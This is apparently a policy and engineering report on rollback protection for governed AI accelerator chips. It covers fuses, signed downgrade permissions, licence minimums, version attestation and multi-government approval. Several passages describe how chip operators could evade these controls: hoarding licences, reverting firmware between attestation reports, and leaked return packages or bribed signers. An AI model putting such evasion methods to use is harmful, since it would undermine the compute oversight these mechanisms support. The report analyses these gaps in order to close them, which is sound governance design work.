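| Help for owners who want to go back | A new motherboard if the phone no longer starts | Contact after-sales service |
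| Duration | Permanent | Until the next routine update |

If the developers were right about the fuse, no update could make a phone with a minimum of 1 accept software numbered 0, so OnePlus could keep its promise to allow downgrades on those phones only by reissuing the older systems with the number 1. Journalists nevertheless accepted the promise. Sattelberg, in *OnePlus says its anti-rollback measures are only temporary, downgrades returning soon*, expected owners to wait a month or two. Mohammed, in *OnePlus Confirms Anti-Rollback Bricking Issue Is Temporary*, wrote that custom systems would be possible again.

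OnePlus may have begun to reissue older systems in a form that a phone with a burned fuse can run. In an undated update, DroidWin reported that OnePlus was again releasing packages for downgrading from version 16 of OxygenOS, the system on its phones sold outside China. DroidWin did not give the packages' security versions, but its list of software to avoid on the OnePlus 12 and 13 includes one build of the previous generation, 15.0.0.862. If that build has security version 1, it is such a reissue. OnePlus has not confirmed this.

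Users later read the number out of the software files. *Oneplus 13 OP13 Anti Rollback Level (ARB=1)?*, a thread on the forum of the alternative phone system /e/OS, includes one owner's record of every update on a European OnePlus 13. Version 16.0.0.210 was the last with the number 0, and 16.0.5.703, which included the April 2026 security fixes, had 1. A user in *Oneplus 13 mit ARB = 1*, a thread on the forum of another such system, found the number 1 in version 16.0.7.201 too. So the routine updates that followed the promise kept the higher number, and neither thread records a phone going back from 1 to 0.

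Outside developers solved part of the problem. The owner of the European phone checked that /e/OS now carried the number 1 and installed it successfully on a phone whose minimum was 1. A later poster with newer versions of both systems tried four times and failed, and nobody in the thread established why. A governed chip would not have this option, because it would run only software the manufacturer had signed.

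The published lists of affected phones were unreliable. Android Authority and DroidWin's news page both named the OnePlus 15 with version 16.0.3.503 among the phones with the fuse, but the table in DroidWin's *How to Check Anti RollBack Index of OnePlus Device & Firmware*, checked on 2 February, gives that version an index of 0. The same table gives the OnePlus 12 an index of 1, although 9to5Google's *OnePlus update starts bricking phones when you try to install older software* had reported that it was not yet affected. To check for themselves, owners had to unpack the software and run a third-party tool, and danielspringer.at's *What ARB 1 means* warns that a tool's failure to detect a raised index does not prove that the index is 0. A maker of AI chips could avoid this confusion by listing the security version and the requested minimum beside every download.

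The phones also reacted badly to a version that they should simply have rejected. *I've been a OnePlus fan for 12 years* (2026), a column in Android Authority, argues that a better implementation would show an error message and leave the working system alone. Caliptra does this for updates that arrive through its normal route, so an operator who tries to install a release that is too old still has a working chip.

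In July 2026, Jonnalagadda (2026) reported in *It's official* that OnePlus was leaving the United States and Europe and winding down OxygenOS, while its businesses in India and China would continue. Owners whose phones block older versions of the system will depend on whatever the company still publishes for them. AI accelerators stay in use for years and pass to second owners, and their maker may also leave a market. A regulator that requires a permanent minimum version should therefore decide in advance who will hold the signing key if the manufacturer stops using it.

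### A fleet of 100,000 chips

The timeline below compares raising the minimum on day 0 with raising it after 15 days, the wait calculated in the previous section. All the figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

- There are 100,000 chips, and 60,000 of them install release D on day 0. It has security version 3 and the lower allowance. The other 40,000 still run release C, with version 2.
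- On day 3, the lower allowance halts jobs on 15,000 of the updated chips. They do no useful work until they have different rules.
- The manufacturer confirms the fault by the end of day 3. It needs six more days to build, sign and test a reissue.
- Changing the release on all the affected chips takes two days, with half of them changing on each day. A chip loses the whole day on which it changes.
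- An idle chip costs its operator $50 a day.

| Day | Minimum raised on day 0 | Minimum raised after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 chips install D and raise their minimum to 3 | 60,000 chips install D and keep their minimum at 2 |
| 3 | 15,000 chips halt; the manufacturer withdraws D | 15,000 chips halt; the manufacturer withdraws D |
| 4 | The chips refuse C, so operators wait | Operators start going back to C |
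| 5 | 15,000 chips still idle | The last affected chips return to C |
| 10 | The manufacturer publishes the reissue, with security version 3 | The manufacturer publishes the same reissue |
| 11 | The last affected chips install the reissue | Operators replace C with the reissue at a convenient time |
| 15 | No change | Minimum rises to 3, and chips still running C will refuse it at their next start |

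If the minimum is raised on day 0, all 15,000 chips are idle from day 3 through day 10 and half are idle on day 11, a loss of 127,500 chip-days, or about $6.4 million. With the 15-day wait, all are idle on days 3 and 4 and half on day 5, a loss of 37,500 chip-days, or about $1.9 million. The wait saves $4.5 million.

On day 15, any chip that went back to C and is still running it also raises its minimum version, so it rejects C at its next restart. The reissued update arrives on day 10, leaving five days to install it. If testing runs a week late, the manufacturer has to sign an order delaying the increase, and that order has to reach every chip that went back.

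The wait has a smaller downside for the regulator than it may seem. For 15 days, 60,000 chips could have returned to the old allowance, but another 40,000 had not installed release D and would have kept the old allowance under either plan. In this example, the regulator restores the old allowance anyway. If the new allowance had been right, evaders would have gained up to 15 extra days on the old one.

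Two less burdensome precautions would reduce the loss without a wait. If the manufacturer has already built and tested a copy of D with the old allowance, it could sign that copy on day 4 and publish it on day 5. It could also offer D to only 1,000 chips at first, of which 250 (a quarter) would halt.

| Plan | Chip-days lost | Cost at $50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Raise on day 0, reissue built after the fault | 127,500 | $6.4 million |
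| Raise on day 0, tested twin ready | 52,500 | $2.6 million |
| Raise after 15 days | 37,500 | $1.9 million |
| Raise on day 0, 1,000 chips first | 2,125 | $0.1 million |

The small first group looks best by a wide margin only because the example assumes it has the same mix of work as the whole fleet. Operators who volunteer to go first may be the ones with short jobs, which an eighteen-hour allowance never interrupts. The fault would then stay hidden until the other 59,000 chips installed the release, and the loss would be almost the same as in the first row. The manufacturer should therefore choose the group by the kind of work its chips do and include some that run the longest jobs.

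## Giving signed permission to go back

A reissue is slow because engineers have to build and test a new file. In the fleet example, the old file, release C, was still running on 40,000 other chips, so the regulator could sign a short message that lets a halted chip run release C even though the chip's minimum version is 3. The message would leave the fuses unchanged and make an exception to them, limited to one chip, one release and a short time.

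Suppose every chip raises its minimum on day 0 and the regulator signs these permissions on the night of day 3. Operators go back to C on days 4 and 5, as they did under the 15-day trial, and lose the same 37,500 chip-days, or about $1.9 million. They lose another 15,000 chip-days, or $750,000, for each further day the regulator takes to decide.

A draft internet standard for firmware updates leaves room for approved rollbacks. In it, Moran requires a rising sequence number to stop attackers from reverting an update "against the policies of the relevant authority". A rollback that the authority has approved does not violate its policies, but a device cannot recognise that approval from the sequence number alone.

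On many chips, the permanent start-up code checks each release's version against the fuses, so the manufacturer has to build the exception for signed rollbacks into that code before it sells the chip.

### What the permission has to contain

No AI chip maker appears to have published a permission of this kind, so the design below is invented. Apple does use three of its five parts on phones.

The simplest permission would be a signed message allowing release C. Operators could copy it to every chip and keep it for good, so it would lower the minimum for the whole fleet. Five restrictions prevent this. In the example, chip 0481 has a minimum of 3 and last used licence number 40.

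| Part of the permission | Value in the example | What an operator could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | 0481 | Use one chip's permission on every other chip |
| Exact release | Fingerprint of release C | Go back to release A, which accepts forged licences |
| Random number from the chip | Drawn when the operator asks | Collect permissions during a real fault and save them for later |
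| Expiry | Licence 42 | Stay on release C indefinitely |
| Single use | The chip replaces its random number on leaving C | Return to D for an inspection, then use the same permission again |

A *fingerprint* is a short value computed from a whole file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. It identifies a release more precisely than a security version does. In the first example, releases 2.0 and 2.1 share security version 2, but the manufacturer might know of a flaw in only one of them. If the chip keeps its rules in a separate file, the permission should contain the fingerprints of both the firmware and the rules, so that an operator cannot pair old rules with firmware that misreads them.

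The chip keeps a copy of its random number in protected storage and accepts only a permission that contains the same number. The number has to be long, because otherwise an operator with a saved permission could keep requesting new numbers until the old one came up again. At one request a second, this would take about 18 hours on average for a 16-bit number, which has 65,536 possible values, but longer than the age of the universe for a 128-bit number.

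The chip can count the expiry in licences, as it does the trial period. At each start, it applies this rule:

accept the release if its signature is valid and either *s* ≥ *m*, or the chip holds a valid permission for this chip and this release, containing the stored random number, and the last licence used is below the limit.

Chip 0481 starts release C after using licence 40, then uses licences 41 and 42. At the next start, the last licence used is 42, which is no longer below the limit, so the chip refuses to run C. Someone who had hoarded twenty old licences could use only two of them.

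The rule takes effect only when the chip starts, and an operator might not restart it for months. Every release, including the first, should therefore restart the chip when a licence runs out. If a manufacturer adds this behaviour only in release D, chips running release C will not have it.

The random number makes each permission single-use. When the chip next starts a release at or above its minimum, it draws a new number, and the old permission stops matching. This is inconvenient if release C crashes and the chip falls back to D, because the permission ends and the operator has to ask for another.

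The regulator should refuse to sign permissions for some releases. A and B accept forged licences, so a permission to return to either would make the chip concerned vulnerable to them again, and nobody needs to go back to those releases. A permission restores old code as well as old rules, so a reissue is safer whenever there is time to make one.

A permission does have an advantage over a reissue when the regulator later settles on a compromise. After reissuing the old allowance as release F, the manufacturer had to use another security version to stop operators going back to F. If the regulator had issued permissions instead, no looser release with version 4 would exist, so the compromise could also carry version 4 and the chips would not use up another fuse step.

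### Apple's signing service

Apple has used individual permissions for years and requires one for every installation, whether the new version is later or earlier than the current one. Apple's *Secure software updates* describes the process.

1. The device sends Apple's authorisation server a fingerprint of each part of the software it is about to install, a random number, and its ECID, an identity number unique to its chip.
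2. The server compares the fingerprints with those of the versions that Apple currently permits.
3. If they match, the server adds the ECID and signs the result.
4. When the device starts, it checks that the signature comes from Apple and covers both the installed software and the device's own ECID.

Apple can therefore block an old version without burning fuses on millions of phones, because it can edit the list of permitted versions on its server. Once Apple stops signing a version, no device can newly install it. If a new release proved faulty, Apple could resume signing the previous one, and the four steps would not prevent a phone from installing it. This is an inference from the published steps, and other protections on a particular phone might still interfere.

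Apple sets no period for which an older version stays available, and explains only that it can stop signing versions with known vulnerabilities. The operator of a thousand accelerators would need a guaranteed period for reversing an update in order to plan a rollout. A regulator that copied Apple's signing service should publish with each release the last date for returning to an older version, and keep the right to end the period early if somebody discovers a vulnerability.

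Closing the window does not affect a device that already runs the old version, because the start-up check uses the signature the device received at installation. Apple describes no expiry date for that signature. If a governed chip worked the same way, an operator who reinstalled C before the window closed could run it for as long as the chip lasted, so the permission in the invented example has an expiry date.

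Apple's description of the start-up check mentions only the software and the ECID. The random number protects the exchange with the server. Someone who can copy a device's storage, including the signed data, and restore it later might get an old version to start again. Few phone owners can do that, but the operator of a governed chip can, so the governed chip should check the random number at every start.

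The signing server has to be reachable. Apple says that a device with Apple-designed silicon always needs a connection to Apple to update, even if it gets the update files from a Mac on the same network. While the service is down, no such device can install any release, even the newest. A governed chip with fuses could avoid most of this dependence, because it would need signed permission only to install a version below its minimum.

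Operators without a network connection could send their requests as a file. Each permission would be a few hundred bytes, so permissions for the 15,000 halted chips would total a few megabytes, small enough to email. The chips would have to keep their random numbers through a power cut, or the operator would have to start again.

This also requires trusting whoever controls the server, since they can permit any version on any device, and can do so for one customer without telling the others. Phone owners already trust Apple to write the software, so trusting its server adds little risk. But with governed chips, a bribed employee or an intruder could sell permissions to evaders.

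The Update Framework, a specification for securing software update systems, forbids relying on keys in automated use for anything that users ultimately trust when they install files. A server that signs thousands of permissions a day needs such a key. The regulator can limit the damage from a break-in by using two keys. One is kept offline and signs a short list of releases to which chips may return. The server uses the other only to add the chip identity, random number and expiry. An intruder on the server could then let evaders go back to C, but not to A.

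### Tokens and forced downgrades in data centres

NVIDIA's network adapters, which connect servers in AI data centres, come close to such a system. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update*, ConnectX-4 and later adapters check a new firmware file's signature, confirm that it is meant for the same model, and reject any version on a forbidden list. NVIDIA's *Generating Firmware Secure and NV LifeCycle Configurations Files* explains how an administrator fills in the list, which holds up to 32 versions.

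NVIDIA's tools also create *tokens*, small files that unlock extra functions on named adapters. NVIDIA (2023) lists tokens that apply to particular network addresses. Later tools added "challenge-based" tokens, supported on ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 devices. The name suggests that the adapter supplies a random value for use in creating the token, as a phone sends one to Apple's server.

These tokens have a different purpose, however. NVIDIA's comparison of adapters with and without its CS token shows that the token allows debugging functions, such as writing to internal registers, but the entry for installing firmware is the same in both cases. NVIDIA therefore has most of the tools needed to tie a permission to one device, but its public documents do not show it using these tools to permit an older version.

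On complete AI servers, the operator can force a downgrade through a much simpler process that needs no approval from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade* describes the steps. The operator logs in to the server's management controller with their own password, switches on a flag called ForceUpdate, installs the older package and switches the flag off again. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide*, which covers the company's own AI servers, still listed the procedure in 2026. For one of its switches, NVIDIA documents an update command that ignores version checks, but restricts it to the BIOS and calls it a last resort.

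The flag may switch off only the controller's comparison of release numbers and leave any minimum in the separate security device in force. Even so, the procedure shows that data-centre customers are used to going back to an earlier release on their own authority. A rule that made them ask a regulator first would take that ability away.

### Pushing the version number too high

A saboteur who stole the manufacturer's signing key could sign a release with an enormous security version. Any chip that installed it and raised its minimum would then refuse the manufacturer's genuine releases as too old. The Update Framework calls this a *fast-forward attack*. An operator who wants looser rules has no reason to do this, since they want to get below the minimum and could use a stolen key to sign firmware with no rules at all. But a rival company or a hostile government might want to disable somebody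 else's data centre.

*Mercury* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos, 2017) examines the attack on shared-code repositories such as the Python Package Index. In its system, the repository signs a list of every project's current version number, and the user's computer refuses any list in which a number has gone down. Suppose a project's genuine file is version 2, and an intruder who controls the repository signs a list that gives its version as 1,000. The user's computer will not install the file because it doesn't match the list. After the intruder is gone, a correct list giving version 3 looks like an attempt to go back.

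Kuppusamy and colleagues considered this much less serious than a rollback attack because it only blocks installation, which an intruder who controls the repository can do more simply by sending nothing. They added the condition that users must be able to recover securely afterwards. The Update Framework, which adopted their design, meets this condition with *root keys*, which outrank the other keys and which their holders keep offline.

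1. Administrators restore the repository from an offline backup made before the break-in.
2. The holders of the root keys sign a new root file that replaces the stolen keys. If the root keys themselves change, enough holders of both the old and the new ones have to sign.
3. Each user's computer checks that the root file's number is exactly one higher than the last, so an attacker cannot inflate that number in a single jump.
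4. The computer sees that the lower keys have changed. It deletes the lists it had stored under the old keys, and the inflated numbers go with them.
5. It downloads new lists, signed with the new keys, and starts counting from those.

Deleting the stored numbers would normally let an attacker supply an old list, but it is safe here because the computer no longer trusts the keys that signed the old lists. Based on figures that Kuppusamy and colleagues took from the Python Package Index in 2014, each user would have to download about 320 kilobytes to recover.

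The fourth step is impossible with fuses. A signature from a higher key can make a chip ignore a burned fuse, but nothing can turn the fuse back to 0. Suppose a thief uses a stolen key to sign a release that pushes an eight-step counter from 2 to 8. The manufacturer can get the chip working again with a release numbered 8, but the counter is full, so the chip will keep accepting the thief's release unless the manufacturer can retire the stolen key.

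A chip designer can build a limited version of The Update Framework's recovery by giving each signing key its own row of fuses. This is an invented extension, and it has drawbacks that the original lacks. With eight steps stored three times each, a row takes 24 fuses, so three keys need 72. When the root key holders retire the first key, the chip burns a marker for that key, ignores its row, and begins counting on the second key's empty row. The count can safely restart at 0 because every release signed with the first key now fails the signature check. The manufacturer has to install a release signed with the second key before the first is retired, or the chip will have no release it can start. Three keys allow two such recoveries.

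The designer could instead keep the minimum in rewritable protected storage and let the root keys reset it. Recovery would then work as often as necessary, but anyone with enough root keys could lower the minimum on every chip, though a thief with only the keys for ordinary releases could not. The Update Framework gives its root keys similar power. If attackers steal enough of them to sign a root file, its guidance describes safe recovery as nearly impossible and recommends assuming that the attackers have taken over the affected machines.

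Limiting the size of each raise, as suggested earlier, also slows the attack. If a chip may burn only one step per licence, going from 2 to 8 takes six licences, or about 46 days with Petrie's sample allowance. That gives the manufacturer time to notice and retire the key, though an honest chip that had missed several updates would catch up just as slowly. Moran's draft allows the sequence number to be a date and time, so a chip with a trusted clock could easily spot a number from fifty years ahead.

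### Return packages signed in advance

All the permissions described so far require someone to sign during an emergency. A manufacturer could avoid this by preparing a *return package* alongside each release. When it signed release D, it would also sign permission to go back from D to C and store that permission securely. If D turned out to be faulty, the manufacturer would publish the package within the hour, even if the signing service were down. A trusted third party could hold a copy in case the manufacturer closed. No deployed system provides evidence on this design, so this assessment is based on the fields of the permission.

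| Part of the permission | Signed on request | Signed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Yes | Yes, with one package per chip |
| Exact release | Yes | Yes |
| Random number from the chip | Yes | No, because the chip has not drawn it yet |
| Expiry | Counted from the request | Counted from the chip's first use of the package |
| Single use | Yes | Yes, if the chip records the use |

Without the random number, a package works whenever its holder loads it. An operator who obtained the packages for release D could install D, let the chips raise their minimum, pass an inspection and then go back to C. The manufacturer therefore cannot send the packages to operators with the release, and must guard them as carefully as a signing key. At 300 bytes each, packages for 60,000 chips would total 18 megabytes, small enough for a departing employee to carry out on a memory stick.

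Whether the speed is worth the risk depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the release has a fault that needs the package, *d* the days saved, *v* the cost of each idle day, *u* the probability of a leak, and *H* the harm if one happens. Signing in advance pays only if

p·d·v > u·H.

The product of *d* and *v* is the loss that the package avoids if a fault occurs. In the fleet example, suppose a fault has a 10 percent chance and the package saves two idle days, each costing $750,000. The expected saving is $150,000. If the chance of a leak is 2 percent, the package is worth having only if a leak would do less than $7.5 million of harm.

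The harm from a leaked package depends on how much the two releases differ. If C differs from D only in the size of its licences, a package that expires after two licences limits each chip to about fifteen days on the old allowance. But when the manufacturer first adds a licence test, the previous release has no test and would not count licences towards an expiry. A leaked package for returning to that release would undo the whole licensing scheme on every chip it covered, so the manufacturer should never sign one.

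Requiring a secret number to use the return package would reduce the risk. Before publishing D, the manufacturer picks a long secret number and puts its fingerprint inside D. The chip accepts the return package only together with a number that matches the fingerprint. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the secret, so a stolen package is useless by itself. In an emergency, the manufacturer publishes the secret. A 256-bit secret is 64 hexadecimal characters long, so an engineer at an isolated site could take it down over the telephone.

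Once the secret is published, it works on every chip the packages cover, including those on which D runs well. The chip can limit this by accepting the package only while D passes the version check. When release E raises the minimum to 4, the chip refuses both D and the package. Operators who never install E can still go back until something else forces them to update.

The locked package is most useful for sites without a network connection and for faults that occur while the signing service is down. It helps much less where a working service can respond within a day. Saving that day is worth about $75,000 per release, assuming the same 10 percent chance of a fault.

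## Using licences, version reports and joint approval in place of a permanent limit

Permissions and return packages make exceptions to a limit that the chip has burned into its fuses. A designer could instead choose a limit that expires, or one that reveals a rollback without preventing it. The three 2025 papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) describe both. Their *guarantee processor*, which controls the accelerator, may follow rules that several governments set together.

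Nobody appears to have built such a chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a review of the field, calls research on hardware-based AI licensing "nascent". The examples below are therefore invented, except for AMD's version reports, which exist on servers today.

### A minimum version in each licence

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, as mentioned earlier, Petrie and Aarne put a minimum version in each licence. With *s* for the security version of the running release and *l* for the minimum in the current licence, the rule is:

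run if the licence is valid and has not run out, and *s* ≥ *l*.

The minimum version stored in fuses can only rise, but the minimum *l* set by a licence lasts only as long as that licence, and the next licence may set a lower one. Petrie and Aarne designed this mechanism to force updates on unwilling operators, and it also gives the regulator a way to undo an update.

Suppose a chip uses 90-day licences. Release 7 lets 10,000 chips work together on one job, and release 8 cuts this to 1,000. Each release's number is also its security version. Because of a bug, release 8 also counts chips working on neighbouring jobs, so it halts some lawful work.

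| Day | What happens | Licence in force | Its minimum | Releases the chip can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | The chip starts licence 20 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| 0 | The manufacturer publishes release 8, and the regulator puts a minimum of 8 in all new licences | 20 | 7 | 7 or 8 |
| 60 | Licence 20 runs out | 21 | 8 | 8 |
| 65 | Release 8 halts a lawful job | 21 | 8 | 8 |
| 67 | The regulator signs a relief licence, and the operator loads it | 22 | 7 | 7 or 8 |
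| 90 | The manufacturer publishes release 9, which counts correctly | 22 | 7 | 7, 8 or 9 |
| 157 | Licence 22 runs out | 23 | 9 | 9 |

On day 67 the operator reinstalls release 7, which is already known to work, and the chip uses no fuses. The relief licence names one chip, so it doesn't loosen the restrictions on any other, but it leaves release 7 usable for 67 days after the correction comes out. A 30-day licence would have been long enough, with a second one if the correction was late.

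Because each licence names a chip, the regulator can also introduce a rule in stages. It can first set the minimum version to 8 in licences for 1,000 chips and keep it at 7 for the rest until the new rule has worked for a few weeks. Chip-specific licences also let a regulator favour one company over another, which a minimum version built into a public release does not allow.

### How long an operator can ignore an update

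An operator who renewed the day before release 8 came out can put off installing it for 89 days. If renewal dates are spread evenly across the 90 days, the average delay is about 45 days. Operators who install release 8 early can treat the time left on their licence as a trial and go back to release 7 at any point during it. The length of the trial depends on when the licence ends, so a chip whose licence ends tomorrow gets one day. The regulator can give every chip at least a few weeks by keeping the minimum release at 7 in new licences for that long.

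Shorter licences make a new rule take effect sooner but require more renewals. A fleet of 100,000 chips needs about 400,000 licences a year if each lasts 90 days, and about 5.2 million if each lasts a week. The files are tiny, but someone has to carry them into data centres that have no network connection. Petrie and Aarne suggest *data diodes*, devices that let data pass in only one direction, so licences can enter without any data leaving.

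Spare licences lengthen the delay. Suppose the operator in the table had collected licences 21, 22 and 23 before day 0, when they still carried a minimum of 7. The chip could then run release 7 for the 60 days left on licence 20 and another 270 days on the spares. An operator with *h* spare licences of 90 days can keep running the old release for up to 90(*h* + 1) days. Petrie proposes that the regulator require signed evidence that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. If the regulator allows one spare, so that renewals don't interrupt work, the longest delay is about 180 days.

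A licence that ends on a calendar date removes most of the benefit of hoarding, because spare licences expire whether or not the chip has used them. The chip then needs a clock that its operator cannot stop or set back. A counter of clock cycles is easier to build, but it stops while the chip is off. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could secretly leave chips unused to save up running time, and they suggest requiring usage reports. An operator who stored 1,000 chips, each with an unused licence for 90 days of running time, could later run them all for 90 days under the old rules, on a job that the current rules might forbid.

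Chip owners also have a reason to hoard relief licences, since these restore a lower minimum version. The regulator should give each licence an end date or tie it to a random number from the chip, as with the signed permissions described earlier.

### When the update breaks the licence check

Each release checks licences with its own code, so a fault in that code can defeat the limit.

Suppose release 8 rejects every genuine licence, so the chip stops. A relief licence does not help while release 8 is running, because release 8 rejects it too. The operator first has to reinstall release 7, which accepts the relief licence and lets the chip start. This works only if the chip can install software without a licence and its fuses still allow release 7. If the chip raised its fuse minimum to 8 when it installed release 8, the operator has to wait for a reissue.

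One common cause would be a wrong copy of the regulator's key, which Petrie's design keeps inside the firmware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes keeping the key in memory that nobody can change. A faulty update could not damage that copy, but the regulator could not replace the key if a thief stole it.

The opposite fault, accepting forged licences, is worse. If release 8 has it, an operator can forge a licence that never expires and sets any minimum release. The regulator can require release 9 in every new licence, but a chip on release 8 can keep using the forged one. Even a chip that has updated to release 9 could return to release 8, which would then accept the forgery. A minimum of 9 stored in fuses prevents that return, because the permanent start-up code reads the fuses before release 8 runs.

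A licence minimum therefore cannot replace the fuses when the flaw is in the licence check itself. The two work well together:

run if the licence is valid and has not run out, *s* ≥ *m* and *s* ≥ *l*.

The manufacturer would raise *m*, the minimum stored in the fuses, only to block releases that let an operator break the chip's protection. The regulator would use *l* for rule changes, which are more likely to need reversing. Petrie and Aarne also list rollback protection among the features that a guarantee processor needs, so they treat licences as an addition to a permanent minimum.

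The fuses also limit the harm from a stolen licence key. Under a scheme that uses only fuses, the thief can keep chips running but cannot change which rules they follow. Once licences carry minimums, the thief can also lower *l* on any chip, though never below *m*. Petrie suggests having several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of them, sign each licence, which would make the theft harder.

### Letting the chip go back, and showing it

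A milder limit lets the chip run any release that the manufacturer signed, including older ones, but the chip's attestation shows which release is running. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient when operators rely on the chip only to prove how they have used it, because each proof shows which rules applied.

Version reports make a faulty update easier to undo than any of the alternatives do. If release 8 halts a chip, the operator can reinstall release 7 within the hour, without asking anyone for a signature. The next report shows release 7, and whoever reads it has to decide whether to believe the operator's explanation.

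This works only if no one can pass off an old release as a new one. According to enclaive's *TCB versioning*, documentation from a software vendor, AMD's earlier protected virtual machines relied on the processor's firmware to report its own version number, so an operator who found a flaw in old firmware might have made it report any number. AMD's current system, SEV-SNP, derives a signing key from the version numbers of its firmware components and a secret fused into the chip, so each key belongs to one chip and one set of versions. enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI* adds that a processor can compute the key for its current version or any earlier one, but not a later one.

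A simple ladder of secrets shows how such keys can work. AMD's own derivation has to cover several firmware components at once.

1. The factory fuses a random secret into the chip, which serves as the secret for version 100, the highest version the design allows.
2. The fingerprint of that secret is the secret for version 99, the fingerprint of that one is the secret for version 98, and so on down.
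3. At each start, the permanent start-up code reads the version of the release it is about to run. For release 7, it takes 93 fingerprints in a row, hands over the result and locks the fused secret away until the next restart.
4. The release makes a signing key from the secret it received and signs its reports with that key.

Release 7 can compute the secrets for versions 6 and earlier but not for version 8, because fingerprints cannot be reversed. Someone who finds a flaw in release 7 and steals its secret can sign only as version 7 or earlier.

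The reader of a report also needs to know which key belongs to which chip and version. AMD issues certificates that show this, and its *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) includes guidance on fetching the certificates for a new version before a data centre updates to it. The Linux kernel documentation describes a command that sets the version shown in the reports for a whole server. An operator can use it to understate a chip's version but not to overstate it, because the ladder gives the chip no key for a higher version.

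All of this depends on the fused secret staying private. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) reported a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind these keys from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Anyone with that secret can compute the key for every version, so a server running old firmware could sign its reports as if it had the newest.

AMD also designed its protection against a different kind of attacker. When researchers reported an attack that needs administrator privileges and physical access to the motherboard, AMD replied in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no fix because such attacks are outside its published threat model. The operator of a governed chip has both kinds of access from the day of delivery.

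### The operator who reports and then goes back

Even an accurate version report describes a chip at only one moment. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) addresses a similar gap in cloud computing and suggests small changes that would let third parties detect when a customer's virtual machine later moves to a vulnerable server.

On a governed chip, the operator could use the gap every month. Suppose a regulator wants a report from 1,000 chips every 30 days.

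1. On day 1, the chips run release 8 and report it.
2. On day 2, the operator reinstalls release 7, and the chips work under the old rules until day 29.
3. On day 30, the operator restores release 8 in time for the next report.

Every version report is true, yet the chips ran under the old rules for 28 of the 30 days. Aarne and Petrie describe this trick in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, and their series generally assumes that chips will block a return to earlier versions.

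The gap matters less for verification. A developer can use receipts that the chips sign for the training itself to prove that it trained a particular model under release 8. Work done under release 7 gets a receipt showing release 7, so an operator who went back to that release cannot produce the proof. A regulator who wants to prevent forbidden training needs something stronger, because it would discover a missing receipt only after the training.

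The regulator could narrow the gap with surprise requests. It would send each chip a random number and demand a signed reply faster than the chip can change releases. If reinstalling and restarting takes ten minutes, a one-minute deadline is short enough. When requests arrive at random, on average once every *d* days, the chance of running the old rules for *T* days without receiving a request is e^(−T/d). For a 20-day training run and requests averaging one a week, that is about 6 percent. However, an operator can blame a missed deadline on a network fault, and a chip without a connection can't reply within a minute.

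The chip's permanent start-up code could also keep a protected record of each release it starts and how long that release runs, which the next report would have to include. The operator in the example would then have to hand over a report showing 28 days on release 7. The start-up code has to keep this record because release 7 does not contain the rule and would not keep the record itself.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes another check, which combines receipts for everything a data centre has done and compares the total with its capacity. The 1,000 chips could do 30,000 chip-days of work in the month. Receipts for release 8 cover 2,000 chip-days, and the operator has to account for the other 28,000. That includes any idle time, which the guarantee processor can also certify. The method covers only chips that the inspector knows about, and Aarne and Petrie point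 out that an owner may claim that some were lost in transit.

Including the fuse minimum in the report, as Petrie proposes, would close the gap completely by proving that the chip cannot go back to an earlier version. But disclosure was attractive because it allowed an easy return, and this proposal would remove that advantage.

### When disclosure may work better between governments

Disclosure has an advantage over enforcement between rival states. If chips enforce a shared set of rules and one state finds a way round them, the other states' chips stay bound. If the chips only report, the other states can drop the limits as soon as they see the violation.

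Aarne and Petrie put this into a simple model. Let *w* be the value of winning an AI race, where keeping the agreement is worth 1. Let *c* be the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and *q* the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins the race if no catastrophe happens. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Keeping the agreement is the better choice if

w·(1 − c)·q < 1.

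With *w* at 1.5 and *c* at 0.1, the agreement holds as long as *q* is below 0.74. Quick detection keeps *q* close to one half, and Aarne and Petrie expect disclosure to do this better than enforced rules. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit on *q* falls to about 0.56, which leaves little room for slow detection. The calculation also assumes that defeat is no better than catastrophe, so it understates how attractive many governments would find cheating.

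*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also describes an intermediate option called a *binding commitment*. An owner locks its chips into a set of rules for a fixed time, in a way that others can verify and the owner cannot cancel early. If the rules turn out to be faulty, the owner must follow them until the commitment expires. The paper suggests that parties who don't yet trust each other take turns committing part of their fleets. This would also limit the damage from a faulty rule, because most of the chips would still be uncommitted when the fault appeared.

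### Rules that need every approver's signature

A single regulator can sign a relief licence overnight, but several governments that share control of the rules have to agree on the repair first.

*International Security Applications* describes a basic arrangement in which the *approvers* are major states or groups of states, and the manufacturer stores their public keys in the guarantee processor during assembly.

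- Every approver has to sign an update before a chip will accept it.
- Each update states its own lifetime, for example three months. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest releases might last only one month, so that fixes for early bugs spread quickly.
- When the lifetime runs out, the chip locks down until the operator installs a newer update.
- A smaller share of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the lifetime of the current update.

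Giving each release an expiry date achieves much of what a minimum version does. If release 7 expires on 31 March, no chip with a working clock will run it in April, even if its fuses allow it, and nobody has to send each chip a separate licence.

Requiring every approver's signature prevents a majority of states from approving rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. However, the approver most willing to accept risk then decides how strict the rules can be, and agreement takes time. If each release expires after three months, the approvers have to agree on a new release or an extension about four times a year.

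### How one refusal can block a repair

Suppose release 8 has a counting bug and all five approvers signed it. Release 9 corrects the bug, but it also needs all five signatures. Four approvers sign, and the fifth refuses because the bug has idled a rival's data centres or because it wants a concession on something else. Its signature on release 8 doesn't oblige it to sign release 9, so the halted chips stay halted.

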